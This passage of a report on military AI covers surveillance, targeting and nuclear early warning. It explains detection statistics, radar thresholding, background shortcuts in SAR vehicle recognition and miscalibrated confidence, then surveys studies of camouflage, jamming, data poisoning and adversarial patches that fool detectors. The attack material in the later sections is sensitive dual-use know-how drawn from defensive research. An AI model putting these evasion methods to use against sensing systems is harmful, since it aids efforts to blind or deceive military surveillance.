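# AI in military surveillance, command and nuclear early warning: speed, reliability and risk

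## What these systems do and how their accuracy is measured

Armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) to search sensor data for objects of military interest, combine reports from different sources and help commanders choose a response. Collecting and interpreting this information is called intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance (ISR). Command, control, communications and intelligence (C3I) is the wider set of people, procedures and equipment that turns information into orders. One part of it, nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), warns of nuclear attack and transmits decisions about nuclear weapons. American NC3 consists of about 250 systems on the ground, in the air and in space, according to an estimate in the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026).

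These fields overlap. Shanahan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, points out that many ordinary sensors and networks feed into the nuclear system or could do so. Shanahan, a retired US Air Force general who set up the Pentagon's first operational AI programme, worries that leaders in a nuclear crisis may not know that AI has shaped the information in front of them.

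### From sensor to order

Suppose a truck carrying a missile launcher leaves its base at night and drives into wooded country. In the sensing step, a satellite passing overhead records the area with synthetic aperture radar (SAR), which builds an image from echoes collected along the satellite's path and works in darkness and through cloud. Software then marks a bright patch beside a road as a probable vehicle (detection) and assigns it to a class, here "missile launcher" (recognition). Automatic target recognition (ATR) software does both. How fine the classes must be depends on the use. Pierson (2026) notes in *Sensing the Threat* that an analyst can often work with "tank" or "truck", while someone choosing a target may have to tell a T-72 tank from a T-90.

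Forty minutes later, a drone films a similar truck twelve kilometres down the road. Tracking means working out whether both records show the same truck. Fusion combines these records with other sources, such as an intercepted radio transmission, into one estimate of what the vehicle is and where it is. Assessment means judging why the launcher is moving. It may be on exercise, on its way to a workshop, or heading for a place from which it can fire. A commander then decides whether to keep watching, move friendly forces out of range or attack, and sends that decision to a unit as an order. Somewhere along this chain, the work passes from ISR to C3I. If the missile might carry a nuclear warhead, the report may also enter NC3.

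AI can be used at every step. Near the sensor, it can select which images to send over a limited radio link. For detection and recognition, it sorts patterns of pixels into classes. Tracking software predicts where a vehicle will be next and matches new detections to the prediction, and fusion software weighs one source against another. At the assessment stage, a program may flag differences between a new image and an older one, or condense fifty reports into a page. Decision-support systems, which organise information or recommend actions while a person keeps formal authority, can rank the commander's options. Once the commander has chosen, software can draft the order and route it. The US military's Maven Smart System combines several of these functions in one interface.

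These systems use two very different kinds of model. A classifier of sensor data takes an image and outputs a location, a class and a confidence score. Anyone with a set of correctly labelled images can count how often it is right. A large language model takes in text, and sometimes images, and writes text, such as a summary of the night's reports or a recommended course of action. Its errors are harder to count, because a summary can leave out the one report that mattered even if every sentence in it is true. Shanahan distinguishes computer vision in Project Maven from language models for "problem scoping and mission analysis". In September 2025 he judged language models too brittle and opaque for intelligence analysis that bears on nuclear decisions. The models have improved since, but they still have hardly any real nuclear decisions to learn from, which was one of his reasons.

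### Clutter and opponents

Clutter is the sensor return from everything other than the object sought, such as terrain, buildings, sea and cloud. A launcher is easy to find on a bare salt flat but harder to find in a cluttered scene, such as a lorry park or a patch of trees beside a barn with a metal roof, where many things resemble it and some hide it. Clutter can cause errors even when nobody intends to deceive the sensor.

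A setting becomes adversarial when an opponent hides, deceives, jams, or attacks the sensors, data, links or models. The opponent may do this just by moving equipment. In *Rapid broad area search and detection of Chinese surface-to-air missile sites*, Marcum, Davis and colleagues (2017) could not reliably tell active sites from inactive ones on a single satellite image. Crews routinely move mobile missiles between sites or store them in nearby buildings, so an empty launch pad is weak evidence that a site is inactive.

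An error rate measured against background clutter remains a fair guide as long as the background stays similar, but one measured against an opponent reflects only the tricks the opponent had tried by then. Pierson, who argues for much faster adoption of computer vision, concedes that models trained on fixed datasets can go out of date quickly as adversaries modify their equipment.

### From hand-built features to neural networks

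Attempts to automate the reading of reconnaissance images go back to the Cold War, when the US National Photographic Interpretation Center explored early computing methods for its satellite film. In later recognition programs, engineers chose features, such as edges or textures, that ought to distinguish a tank from its surroundings, and a classifier sorted objects by those features. Good features were hard to choose, and the programs of the 1980s and 1990s remained, in Pierson's account, sensitive to weather, lighting and terrain. Deep convolutional neural networks learn their own image filters if given enough labelled examples. In April 2017 Robert Work, then US Deputy Secretary of Defense, committed the Pentagon to this method in a two-page memorandum, the Department of Defense's *Establishment of an Algorithmic Warfare Cross-Functional Team (Project Maven)* (2017). He limited the team's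 first task to detecting and classifying objects in drone video from the campaign against Islamic State. The Department of Defense's *Project Maven to Deploy Computer Algorithms to War Zone by Year's End* reported that summer that the team's chief, Colonel Drew Cukor, spoke of 38 classes of object and hoped that one analyst would eventually do two or three times as much work.

### What the numbers mean

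A system's detection probability is the share of real objects, such as missile launchers, that it reports. Its false-alarm probability is the share of cases without such an object in which it reports one. Engineers can measure both on a test set. They can reduce false alarms by requiring a higher confidence score before the system reports an object, but the system will then miss more launchers.

A commander looking at a report needs to know something else, namely how likely the report is to be right. That is precision, the share of a system's reports that are correct. It depends on detection probability and false-alarm probability, and also on the base rate, meaning how common the object is before any sensor has reported anything. With *d* for detection probability, *f* for false-alarm probability and *b* for the base rate:

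precision = (*d* × *b*) / (*d* × *b* + *f* × (1 − *b*))

Suppose a region holds 20 missile launchers and 100,000 other objects of about the same size, mostly lorries, buses and farm machinery. A detector finds 90% of the launchers and raises a false alarm on only 1% of the other objects.

| | Launchers | Other objects | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported as launcher | 18 | 1,000 | 1,018 |
| Not reported | 2 | 99,000 | 99,002 |
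| Total | 20 | 100,000 | 100,020 |

Of the 1,018 reports, 18 are correct, a precision of about 1.8%. Precision is this low because launchers are so rare in the region that false alarms from 1% of the other vehicles far outnumber correct detections of 90% of the launchers. At a military depot with 20 launchers and 100 other vehicles, the same detector would give 18 correct reports and about one false one, a precision of about 95%. For half of its reports in the larger region to be correct, its false-alarm probability would have to be 0.018%, about 55 times lower than it is.

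The table also shows why a single "accuracy" figure is so uninformative. If accuracy means the share of all objects sorted correctly, this detector scores 99.0%, while a program that never reports a launcher would score 99.98%.

Some researchers avoid that problem by averaging the score on real objects with the score on everything else, so that the useless program gets 50%. Marcum and colleagues used this measure, and their system scored well on it but still produced many false alarms. They trained a neural network on 94 satellite images of Chinese surface-to-air missile sites and, for each site, four images of empty land a few kilometres away. On images held back from training, the network reached an average accuracy of 98.2%. The researchers then ran it over about 88,600 square kilometres of south-eastern China, cut into 19.7 million overlapping squares, and accepted only detections with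 a confidence of at least 99%. Fewer than one square in two thousand produced a detection. Grouping neighbouring detections left 2,079 candidate sites. These included 15 of the 16 real sites in the area, so the precision was about 0.7%.

The network had found the missing site with a confidence of 99.999%, but the grouping step discarded it because it was an isolated detection. A detection probability measured for the network alone may therefore not hold for the whole chain.

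A list that is more than 99% wrong can still be very useful if people can check it and dismiss each wrong entry in a moment. Four people with no experience of image analysis went through the candidates in about 42 minutes on average, a little over a second for each candidate, and about 95% of the sites they accepted were real. Three students with several hundred hours of practice had needed about 60 hours each to search a slightly larger area by eye, with much the same overall accuracy. The novices' speed did lead to some losses, since one of them rejected four real sites that the software had listed. Two experienced reviewers lost none and accepted no false ones.

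Published figures for systems in the field are often less detailed than this. Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven*, citing the news site Defense One, put the accuracy of Maven's first algorithm at about 80% a week after combat trials began in the Middle East. The algorithm was meant to identify people, vehicles and types of building in drone video. The figure might mean that it missed a fifth of them, or that a fifth of its labels were wrong. Without a false-alarm probability and a base rate, nobody can use the figure to work out how far to trust a given label.

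### Why nuclear warning is a different problem

A nuclear early-warning system is also a detector, so the same formula applies, but the base rate is close to zero. Shanahan counts two uses of nuclear weapons in conflict. Both were bombs dropped from aircraft in 1945, before any missile-warning network existed. Engineers can try out sensors on test launches and simulated attacks, but nobody has measured detection probability on a real nuclear missile attack. When attacks are this rare, even a tiny false-alarm probability produces more false alarms than true ones. All the alarms so far have been false, including those caused by a training tape in 1979 and a failed computer chip in 1980. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *On the Precipice* (2026), both incidents put US nuclear forces on heightened alert.

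Errors in nuclear early warning also have far graver consequences than errors on a battlefield. On a battlefield, a false report can kill people in a misidentified truck, and a missed launcher can kill the people it fires on. A false report of nuclear attack could start a nuclear war, while a missed attack could destroy a country's leaders and forces before they respond. Requiring more certainty before a sensor raises an alarm makes a false report less likely but a missed attack more likely, so neither a high nor a low threshold is safe. US practice is to use two kinds of sensor that work on different physical principles, usually infrared satellites and radar, before assessing whether an attack is under way.

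The time available for checking also varies. Shanahan notes that leaders might have days or weeks to deliberate in some crises, but only minutes under launch-on-warning, where a state fires its own missiles before the attacker's arrive. The novices in the Chinese study could take 42 minutes over their list because the missile sites stayed in place.

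## Finding and recognising objects in cluttered scenes

In the launcher example, the detector raised a false alarm on 1% of the other vehicles. With radar, engineers set this rate in advance by deciding how far an echo must stand out from its surroundings before the software reports it. Another program then identifies the reported object. *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) traces this separation of detection from identification to a system that Lincoln Laboratory in the United States proposed in 1993. The system discarded the parts of a radar image that plainly held no target, removed natural objects that remained, then sorted what was left into classes. Neural networks now do much of this work, but the older threshold method shows most clearly how clutter causes errors.

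### Setting a threshold

A radar image is a grid of cells, each recording the power of the echo from one patch of ground or sea. The simplest detector reports every cell whose power exceeds a fixed threshold. It works only while the background stays at the level the engineers expected. MathWorks, which makes engineering software, simulated a fixed threshold in its guide *Constant False Alarm Rate (CFAR) Detection* and got about one false alarm per thousand cells. When the background noise rose by one decibel, or about a quarter, the false alarms quadrupled.

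Cell-averaging constant-false-alarm-rate detection (CA-CFAR) adjusts the threshold to the local clutter. For each cell in the image, the software does the following:

1. It skips the few cells next to the tested one (guard cells), because a large vehicle's echo may spill into them.
2. It averages the power in *N* reference cells beyond the guard cells.
3. It multiplies this average by a fixed number to get the threshold.
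4. It reports a detection if the power in the tested cell exceeds the threshold.

With this method, the false-alarm rate in the simulation stayed at about one per thousand after the noise had risen.

The multiplier in step 3 depends only on *N* and on *P*_fa, the false-alarm probability that the engineers want:

multiplier = *N* × (*P*_fa^(−1/*N*) − 1)

*Direction of Arrival Estimation with Virtual Antenna Array* (2025) applies this form of the formula to simulated radar data, with 56 reference cells. The formula requires clutter power to follow an exponential distribution, the cells to vary independently, and the tested cell to have the same average clutter as its reference cells (Weinberg, *An Introduction to Radar Sliding Window Detectors*, 2017). In an exponential distribution with average power *m*, a cell exceeds power *t* with probability e^(−*t*/*m*), so very strong echoes are very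 rare.

The derivation is short. Let the threshold be τ times the sum of the reference cells, so that the multiplier on their average is *N*τ. For any given set of reference cells, clutter in the tested cell exceeds the threshold with probability e^(−τ × sum/*m*). This is a product of *N* factors, one for each reference cell, and the expected value of each factor is 1/(1 + τ). Hence

*P*_fa = (1 + τ)^(−*N*)

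and solving for τ gives the multiplier. The average clutter power *m* has dropped out, which is why the false-alarm probability stays constant when the clutter everywhere grows stronger or weaker.

With 16 reference cells and a false-alarm probability of one in a million (10^−6), the multiplier is about 21.9. If the engineers knew the average clutter power exactly, a multiplier of 13.8 would be enough. The threshold has to be higher because the clutter is estimated from only 16 cells, and this makes the detector miss some weak targets. More reference cells would allow a lower threshold, but they would also cover more ground, so some would be more likely to lie on a different kind of terrain.

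The method breaks down where the terrain changes. At the edge of a wood, the tested cell may lie among trees while its reference cells lie on grass. If the clutter in the tested cell is on average ten times stronger than in the reference cells, the false-alarm probability becomes (1 + τ/10)^(−*N*), or about 13%. On uniform ground, an image of 100 million cells would produce about 100 false alarms at the one-in-a-million setting. If one cell in a thousand lay at such an edge, those cells would add nearly 13,000 more.

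Weinberg's formula for detecting a real target is the same, so a vehicle that raises the average power in its cell tenfold also has a 13% chance of setting off the detector. CA-CFAR cannot distinguish this vehicle from the edge of the wood because it responds only to contrast.

Strong clutter among the reference cells has the opposite effect, because it raises the threshold and hides real targets. If a vehicle makes its cell about 100 times brighter than the surrounding clutter, the detector in this example would find it 81% of the time on uniform ground, but only 32% of the time if half of the reference cells lay on ground with ten times stronger clutter. Another vehicle nearby can also raise the threshold, so vehicles in a convoy may mask one another. Weinberg simulated a detector with 32 reference cells and found that one strong target among them could seriously reduce detection. Detection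 fell less with a variant that ranks the reference cells and uses the second-strongest instead of the average. However, this variant was slightly worse on uniform clutter and no better at handling changes of terrain.

The exponential distribution suited the radars of the 1960s, whose large cells blended many small echoes. Sharper radars have smaller cells, in which the sea produces strong spikes more often than that distribution predicts, so the detector no longer keeps its false-alarm rate constant. Radar engineers have developed detectors for other distributions, but each of these also depends on a description of the clutter that may not hold everywhere.

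### What a recognition network learns

Passing the threshold shows only that a patch is brighter than its surroundings. A recognition network needs examples to learn whether such a patch is a tank. Engineers cut small images, called chips, out of radar pictures and label each with the type of vehicle in it. The network turns the pixels of a chip into a score for each type. During training, a program compares these scores with the label and slightly adjusts the network's internal weights so that the correct type would score higher. After many thousands of adjustments, the network usually gives the correct type the highest score.

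This procedure does not mark which pixels belong to the vehicle. If all the chips of one tank type show the same patch of grass, the grass predicts the label as well as the tank does, and the network may learn to rely on the grass. Researchers call this a shortcut. Testing the network on images with the same grass will not reveal the problem, because the grass still predicts the label.

For more than 25 years, the main test for radar recognition has been MSTAR, a public set of images of ten types of ground vehicle, including the T-72 tank. The US military collected it on grassland in the 1990s. In the standard test, networks train on images from a radar pointed 17 degrees below the horizontal, then identify vehicles seen at 15 degrees. They now get about 99% right. More than half of the studies in the field still use MSTAR, according to *ATRNet-STAR* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025).

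Shaya (2026), in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, measured how much of such scores depends on the vehicle. Shaya used ConvNeXt, a modern network pretrained on ordinary photographs, and trained one version on whole chips. For a background-only version, Shaya blanked out a square around the vehicle in both the training and test images. A vehicle-only version received only that square. Shaya trained each version three times and averaged the results.

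On MSTAR, the background-only network was given each image chip with a central 96-pixel square blanked out, leaving a frame 16 pixels wide. It still identified the missing vehicle correctly in 73.3% of cases, compared with 10% for guessing. Shrinking the blanked square to 64 pixels raised accuracy only to 74.9%. The useful clues were therefore spread throughout the background, not just in the vehicle's shadow or the ground right beside it.

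Background-only images gave 73.3% and vehicle-only images gave 98.5%, almost the full score, so either part was enough for most chips. These results don't show how much an ordinary network, which sees both, relies on each. Li, Yang and colleagues had already tried to measure this in *Discovering and Explaining the Non-Causality of Deep Learning in SAR ATR* (2023). They divided each MSTAR chip into vehicle, shadow and clutter and replaced one or more of these regions with faint noise. For each region, they calculated how much restoring it raised the score of the correct class, averaged over every order in which the three regions could be put back. This average is the region's Shapley value, a measure from game theory of how much each player contributes to a joint result.

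Clutter accounted for between 27% and 50% of the total, depending on the network. Its share was highest for a small version of ConvNeXt, which got 98% of the test images right although the vehicle itself contributed only 27%. Li and colleagues found one cause in the brightness of the vehicles relative to the ground. This ratio differed between classes but was similar in the training and test sets for each class, so it helped the networks identify the vehicle. When the researchers removed these differences by randomly rescaling the clutter, its share fell, but large networks still used the clutter's texture. The percentages depend on how well the researchers separated vehicle from ground using computer models, which did not always match the radar image.

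### When the scene changes

MSTAR is old and small, so a better dataset might have solved the problem. Liu and colleagues, at China's National University of Defense Technology, spent nearly two years building one, ATRNet-STAR. They flew a radar on a drone over 40 types of civilian vehicle in a city, at a factory and on three kinds of open or wooded ground, at depression angles (measured down from the horizontal) of 15, 30, 45 and 60 degrees. They report 194,324 images, but Shaya points out that this counts each image twice, in two coordinate systems, and that the public release holds 97,375 separate image chips.

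Shaya ran the same comparison on this dataset. The table gives the percentage of vehicles that ConvNeXt identified correctly.

| Test | Guessing | Whole image | Background only | Vehicle only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSTAR, standard test | 10.0 | 99.1 | 73.3 | 98.5 |
| ATRNet-STAR, all scenes in training | 2.5 | 90.8 | 63.3 | 87.3 |
| ATRNet-STAR, two simple scenes in training, tested on the same scenes | 2.5 | 96.8 | 75.6 | 94.7 |
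| ATRNet-STAR, two simple scenes in training, tested on three cluttered scenes | 2.5 | 22.8 | 6.9 | 30.8 |

The background was again informative as long as the network had seen the scene before. One likely reason is that the standard ATRNet-STAR test assigns image chips at random, 70% to training and 30% to testing. Shaya warns that two chips of one vehicle from neighbouring directions are almost duplicates and that a random split will put such chips in both sets. The standard test, which Shaya kept unchanged, has this weakness, so a network may be recognising a parking space that it saw in training from a few degrees away.

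The last two rows show the effect of distribution shift, a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on. Shaya trained the networks on sandstone and bare soil, then tested them in the city, at the factory and in woodland. Accuracy on whole images fell from 96.8% to 22.8%. Showing only the vehicle raised it to 30.8%, with gains in all three new scenes, so the background had been lowering accuracy.

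The background explains only part of the fall, because accuracy still dropped from 94.7% to 30.8% with most of it removed. The vehicles also look different in the new scenes, where buildings and trees can hide them, cast radar shadows across them or add strong echoes. The vehicle-only images still contained a lot of ground, since the square cut-out was 80 pixels across and the typical box around a vehicle was 45 by 45, about a third of the area. A tighter cut-out might help more, or it might remove useful shadow, and Shaya's result doesn't show which.

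Pre-training on radar images did not solve the problem either. SARATR-X is a foundation model, a network trained on a broad collection of data before engineers adapt it to a particular task. It learned from about 180,000 SAR images by filling in hidden parts. On whole images in the two standard tests, it scored about the same as ConvNeXt. With the vehicle removed, however, it scored 79.2% on MSTAR and 67.5% on ATRNet-STAR, four to six percentage points higher than ConvNeXt. Shaya suggests that learning to fill in terrain may have made the model better at recognising terrain, but has not tested the idea.

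In the new scenes, SARATR-X identified only 16.8% of vehicles from whole images and 26.1% from vehicle-only images. It did worse than ConvNeXt, which may not mean much, since SARATR-X scored higher in Liu and colleagues' own benchmark, 19.5% to 16.5%. But no conventional network in that benchmark scored above 33.6% in the new scenes.

### Gaps in angle and in the reference library

A SAR image also changes with the direction of view. When the radar points down more steeply, shadows shorten and different parts of the vehicle give the strongest echoes. Shaya measured the effect by training networks on 14 combinations of depression angles and testing them at the remaining angles. Every combination had the same number of training images, 230 chips per vehicle type. Accuracy averaged 57% when the nearest training angle was 15 degrees away, 39% at 30 degrees and 26% at 45 degrees. Networks trained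 on a single angle scored between 83% and 89% when tested at that angle.

Accuracy varied widely around these averages. A 15-degree difference between training and test angles had little effect between 30 and 45 degrees, where accuracy was about 71%, but a network trained at 45 degrees got only 41.6% right at 60 degrees. Adding training angles did not help when the total number of images stayed the same. A network trained at 30 degrees scored 71.0% at 45 degrees, while one trained on the same number of images split between 15 and 30 degrees scored 63.9%, because it had fewer examples from the more useful angle. The result might be different with many more images at each angle. These tests also used familiar scenes, so an aircraft approaching a new area from a new angle would face both problems at once.

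Armed forces will seldom have pictures of every vehicle from every angle. Shaya imitated an incomplete library by giving the network images of 30 vehicle types at the test angle and withholding them for the other ten. With a 45-degree gap between the training and test angles, accuracy on those ten types was 9.0%, compared with 22.4% when the network had no images of any type at the test angle. The network assigned 89.5% of the images of the ten types to one of the other 30, compared with 75% expected from random guessing. It had apparently learned to associate the look of the test angle with the types it had seen from that angle. At a 15-degree gap, accuracy fell only slightly, from 71.0% to 68.6%.

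This kind of error is hard for an analyst to spot. The network would seem dependable because it got between 69% and 86% of the 30 types in the library right at the test angles. But it would usually mistake a vehicle outside the library for one of those types.

The evidence comes from a single-author preprint on two public datasets. One shows military vehicles on grass in the 1990s, and the other shows civilian cars, buses and lorries parked well apart. Shaya used only the strength of the radar echoes, without the phase and polarisation data that a military system may have, and relied mainly on one network and one foundation model. Shaya also limited the training data for the standard ATRNet-STAR test, which is why ConvNeXt scored 90.8% rather than the 96.0% reported by Liu and colleagues. The comparisons between whole, background-only and vehicle-only images are more dependable than the exact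 scores, because the same limits applied to every version and the differences were much larger than the variation between training runs. How often fielded military systems make these errors is unknown.

### Confidence and calibration

An experimental US Air Force targeting program also performed poorly in 2021 when the sensor's view changed. According to Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, Major General Daniel Simpson said the program had worked well on data from a sensor looking for a single surface-to-surface missile at an oblique angle. When the Air Force gave it data from another sensor, which looked for several missiles from almost directly above, it was right about 25% of the time but, in Simpson's words, "confident that it was right 90 percent of the time". He blamed the training data.

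The figures come from Simpson's spoken remarks, and Defense One doesn't report the number of images or separate counts of misses and false alarms. His phrase could mean that the program's average confidence was 90%, or that it was confident in nine cases out of ten. Air Force Times later wrote that the program had achieved 25% "in real conditions", but the original report describes a test with a different sensor and angle. The experiment is a clear example of poor calibration, but it is five years old and involved one early program, so it is weak evidence of how accurate current systems are.

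A recognition system is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. If it identifies 1,000 objects with 90% confidence, about 900 of those identifications should be correct. If Simpson's figure was an average confidence, about 250 of a similar 1,000 would have been correct. To check calibration, engineers group a system's answers by confidence and count the correct ones in each group. They can then rescale the scores so that answers given with 90% confidence are right about 90% of the time, at least for data like those in the test.

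That condition is easily broken. Many recognition networks convert their scores into percentages that add up to 100% over the classes they know. A vehicle of an unknown type therefore gets a known label, which may score a high percentage only because the other labels fit even worse. A confidence score that matched the launcher detector's precision at the depot would also be far too high across the wider region, because launchers are rarer there, even if the sensor, vehicles and angle were the same.

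Shaya describes the network's wrong answers about missing vehicles as confident, but the published results count only which class it chose. They do not include its confidence scores, so they cannot show that it assigned a high probability to the wrong answers. The Air Force test is direct evidence of overconfidence, though with far less detail about how it came about.

### Small targets in infrared images

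Clutter is a different problem in infrared images, where a distant aircraft or missile may cover only a few pixels. It then has no visible shape or texture, and a bright spot in the background can look the same. *FSGNet* (Zhang, Bao and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with a network that examines patterns at different spatial frequencies, meaning how quickly brightness changes across an image. A small target and a similar-looking patch of background often differ more in these patterns than in brightness.

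Zhang and colleagues compared FSGNet with 16 other methods on four public datasets. On one of them, IRSTD-1K, it detected 92.9% of the targets, about the same as the best of the others, with less than half the false-alarm rate of any other method. It did less well on NUAA-SIRST, where it detected slightly more targets than UIUNet, a competing network, but had a false-alarm rate about 50% higher.

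The team trained and tuned a separate model for each dataset, then tested it on other images from the same collection. These figures therefore show how well the method separates targets from familiar backgrounds, but not how a model would perform with a new sensor or in different sky conditions. The researchers also tested the method with artificial random noise, but structures in clouds and terrain can resemble a target much more closely than random noise does.

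### Remedies

The most obvious remedy is more varied training data, which ATRNet-STAR begins to provide. Shaya's angle tests suggest that the variety should match the expected use. On vehicles seen at 60 degrees, a network trained on images taken at 15 degrees got 22.4% right, while one trained on the same number of images taken at 45 degrees got 41.6%. If a force can make only a few flights, it gains most by collecting images close to the viewing angle it expects to use.

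Those flights may be impossible when the equipment belongs to an opponent. Defense One notes that pictures of Russian or Chinese missiles from many angles are much harder to get than the street scenes used to train driverless cars. Developers can fill some gaps with simulated images, but Zhou and colleagues caution that simulated radar images still differ from measured ones, which limits their use. A simulated background may also introduce new shortcuts.

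Removing the background raised accuracy in the new scenes by 8 percentage points for ConvNeXt and by 9.3 for SARATR-X, with no change to either network's design. Both still misidentified more than two-thirds of the vehicles. The method also requires the vehicle's location. Shaya used boxes that people had drawn, but a system in the field would depend on its own detector, and that detector's errors would affect identification.

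An alternative is background augmentation, in which engineers paste each vehicle onto many backgrounds during training so that no background predicts a particular class. This could teach a network to disregard the ground without anyone having to remove it later. Shaya proposes such experiments but has not run them, and the eight-point gain from blanking out the background does not show how well augmentation would work. Augmentation might be worth trying because, in earlier work on MSTAR that Shaya cites, Geng and colleagues found that accuracy fell to between 50% and 60% when they swapped the clutter in the test images.

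Another approach is to let a model consult known examples when it identifies a vehicle. *SAR-RAG* (2026) describes a system that searches a database for radar images similar to the new one and passes them to a language model that can also process images. Adding this search improved vehicle classification and size estimates. It may work less well when the right vehicle is missing from the database, since the closest match will then be a different vehicle. The experiment with the incomplete library suggests that this risk is serious.

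A system can also give no answer when an object is unlike anything in its image library. The simplest way is to reject every answer below a chosen confidence level, but this fails when the confidence is wrong. In the Air Force test, a cut-off of 80% might have let most errors through. Shaya suggests using the viewing angle instead, because the operator always knows it. If the library has no images of a vehicle type near that angle, the system would pass the case to an analyst.

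Shaya has not tested this rule, and its effect would depend on how engineers applied it. If the software checked only the type that the network had named, it would miss most of the errors in the incomplete-library test, because the network usually chose a type for which it had images at that angle. Checking every type that might be present would catch those errors, but a single gap in the library would then send every image from that angle to an analyst. Neither version would catch a vehicle that was missing from the library entirely.

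## Camouflage, decoys, jamming and attacks on the data

The networks in Shaya's tests made their mistakes without anyone trying to mislead them. In a war, a missile launcher's crew will try to mislead them, and electronic-warfare and cyber units may help. They can change the launcher's appearance, what the sensor receives, the radio link that carries the data, the model's training examples, or the model itself.

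The oldest method is to change how the launcher looks. Netting or branches break up its outline, so the image no longer resembles those in the training set, and the detector misses the launcher or misclassifies it. An inflatable decoy looks enough like a launcher that the detector reports one where there is none.

Jamming a sensor adds energy to the signal it receives. Noise hides real echoes, while false echoes can make a radar image show objects that are not on the ground. If the opponent jams the data link, even a flawless image may reach the analyst late, incomplete or not at all. Jamming satellite navigation doesn't alter the image but makes its location uncertain, so the software may correctly recognise a launcher but place it on the wrong road.

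Data poisoning happens before a model is used. Someone slips false examples or wrong labels into the training data, and the model learns a wrong rule. The resulting error may appear only when an image contains a certain marking. An opponent who steals the finished model can test attacks on an exact copy.

The Atlantic Council's *How NATO can integrate AI to prevail in future algorithmic warfare* lists similar routes: stealing model weights, poisoning training sets, blinding or spoofing sensors and disabling data relays. It adds physical damage to data centres, cables, satellites and drones. Drawing on expert interviews and a workshop, it concludes that the vulnerabilities of military AI are not fundamentally different from existing cyber risks. The consequences could be worse, though, once commanders depend on these systems to see and decide. The paper considers people more vulnerable than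 the data, algorithms or computers, because they fall for phishing and lose skills that they delegate to machines. These are expert judgements, while most of the measured evidence concerns the appearance of objects.

### How an adversarial pattern works

Netting can hide a vehicle from both people and software, while an adversarial pattern targets only the software. A program designs the pattern by calculating which changes to an image would lower a neural network's score for the correct class, while keeping the network's weights fixed. *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, a study by Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues for the US research organisation RAND, cites a well-known case in which a vision program labelled a 3D-printed turtle as a rifle.

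A simplified case shows why small changes to an image can be enough to mislead a classifier. Suppose the score for "launcher" is a sum over 10,000 pixels, each multiplied by a weight of +1 or −1. Random noise that moves every pixel up or down by 0.01 mostly cancels out, typically shifting the score by about 1. If an attacker who knows the weights moves every pixel by 0.01 in whichever direction lowers the score, the score falls by 100. Real networks are more complicated than a sum, but they can also be far more sensitive to a calculated change than to a random one of the same size.

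An attacker who has the exact model can make a white-box attack. One who doesn't must make a black-box attack, which means building a substitute model, designing the pattern against it and hoping that the pattern also fools the real one. Zhang and colleagues at RAND measured the difference on a small network that sorted tiny photographs into ten classes, such as cars, ships and dogs. The network got 73% of unaltered images right. A white-box attack cut this to 8%, and an attacker who knew neither the network's design nor its training data still cut it to 18%. Secrecy therefore gave little protection in this test. But the black-box attacker may have had an easy task, because the attacker's training images closely resembled the defender's and the attacker could alter every pixel of the image file.

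### From image files to an outdoor trial

Most experiments are far removed from battlefield conditions. *SRAW-Attack* (Zhang, Qin and colleagues, 2026) tested slight warping of radar image files. *SAIPAS* (Lemeire, Law and colleagues, 2025) simulated metal reflectors on and around a vehicle. *Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) and *R-PGA* (Lou, Liang and colleagues, 2026) tested printed camouflage on model cars. The RAND team came closest to battlefield conditions by attaching printed patches to a full-size Jeep and filming it from a drone.

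Percentages in the table show the share of attacks that succeeded. In the radar tests, an attack succeeded if the target was assigned the wrong class. In the test by Liu and colleagues, it succeeded if the detector's confidence was below 50%. Lou and colleagues instead report average precision, a score from 0 to 1 that falls when a detector misses vehicles or raises false alarms.

| Study | Target model | What the attacker knew | Image files or simulation | Physical test |
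|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, warped radar images | Eight classifiers trained on MSTAR | The model | 78.6% on average | None |
| Lemeire and colleagues, radar reflectors | AConvNet, a radar classifier | The model, but not the viewing angle | 69.1% | None |
| Liu and colleagues, 1:18 model car | Four detectors used to design the pattern | The models | 76.8% | 65.7% |
| Liu and colleagues, 1:18 model car | Detectors not used in the design | Substitute models only | 80.0% to 82.1% | 70.6% to 72.8% |
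| Lou and colleagues, 1:24 toy car | YOLOv3, a common detector | The model | Score fell from 0.53 to 0.02 | Score fell from 0.91 to 0.28 |
| Zhang and colleagues at RAND, full-size Jeep | Three detectors | The models | Detection fell almost to zero | Effect only below about 30 metres |

In the radar simulation, the attack worked best when the attacker knew the exact direction of view, succeeding up to 99.2% of the time. Reflectors with random positions and orientations fooled the classifier only 7.4% of the time, so most of the effect came from the calculated design rather than from the mere presence of bright objects. The simulation left out radar shadows and echoes that bounce between the vehicle and the reflectors. It also assumed exact placement, and someone would have to realign the reflectors whenever the vehicle moved. Lemeire and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has physically demonstrated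 such an attack on a SAR system.

Warping an image is even further from practice. The method in *SRAW-Attack* distorts the background more than the vehicle, exploiting the background shortcuts that Shaya measured, but its inventors concede that doing this to a real scene "remains challenging". In *Towards Physically Realizable Adversarial Attenuation Patch against SAR Object Detection*, Zhang, Qin and Wang (2026) designed an attack that mimics the effects of electronic jamming. They see strong potential for physical use, but only a field test could confirm it.

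The camouflage of Liu and colleagues was 9 to 11 percentage points less effective on a physical model than in simulation. It worked slightly better against detectors that were not used to design it than against the four that were, which suggests that an attacker may not need the target model. However, the team had compared all the detectors when choosing those four, so the others were not wholly unknown. The camouflage of Lou and colleagues cut YOLOv3's score by 96% in simulation and by 69% on a toy car. It had much less effect on two larger models trained on broader data, whose scores fell only from 0.90 to 0.74 and from 0.94 to 0.67 even in simulation.

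Lou and colleagues photographed the toy from 20 to 50 centimetres away, equivalent to about 5 to 12 metres for a real car. That range suits their research on driverless cars, but surveillance drones usually look from much further away. In RAND's trial, all three detectors located the unpatched Jeep in most frames, although none had a class for Jeeps and one often labelled it a building. The printed patches disrupted the detectors at low altitude, in one example causing the Jeep to be detected as two objects, but they stopped working above about 30 metres because the camera could no longer resolve the pattern. The near-total success on image files was measured on the detectors' own training images, so the fall in the desert also reflects unfamiliar scenery.

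### How realistic the published attacks are

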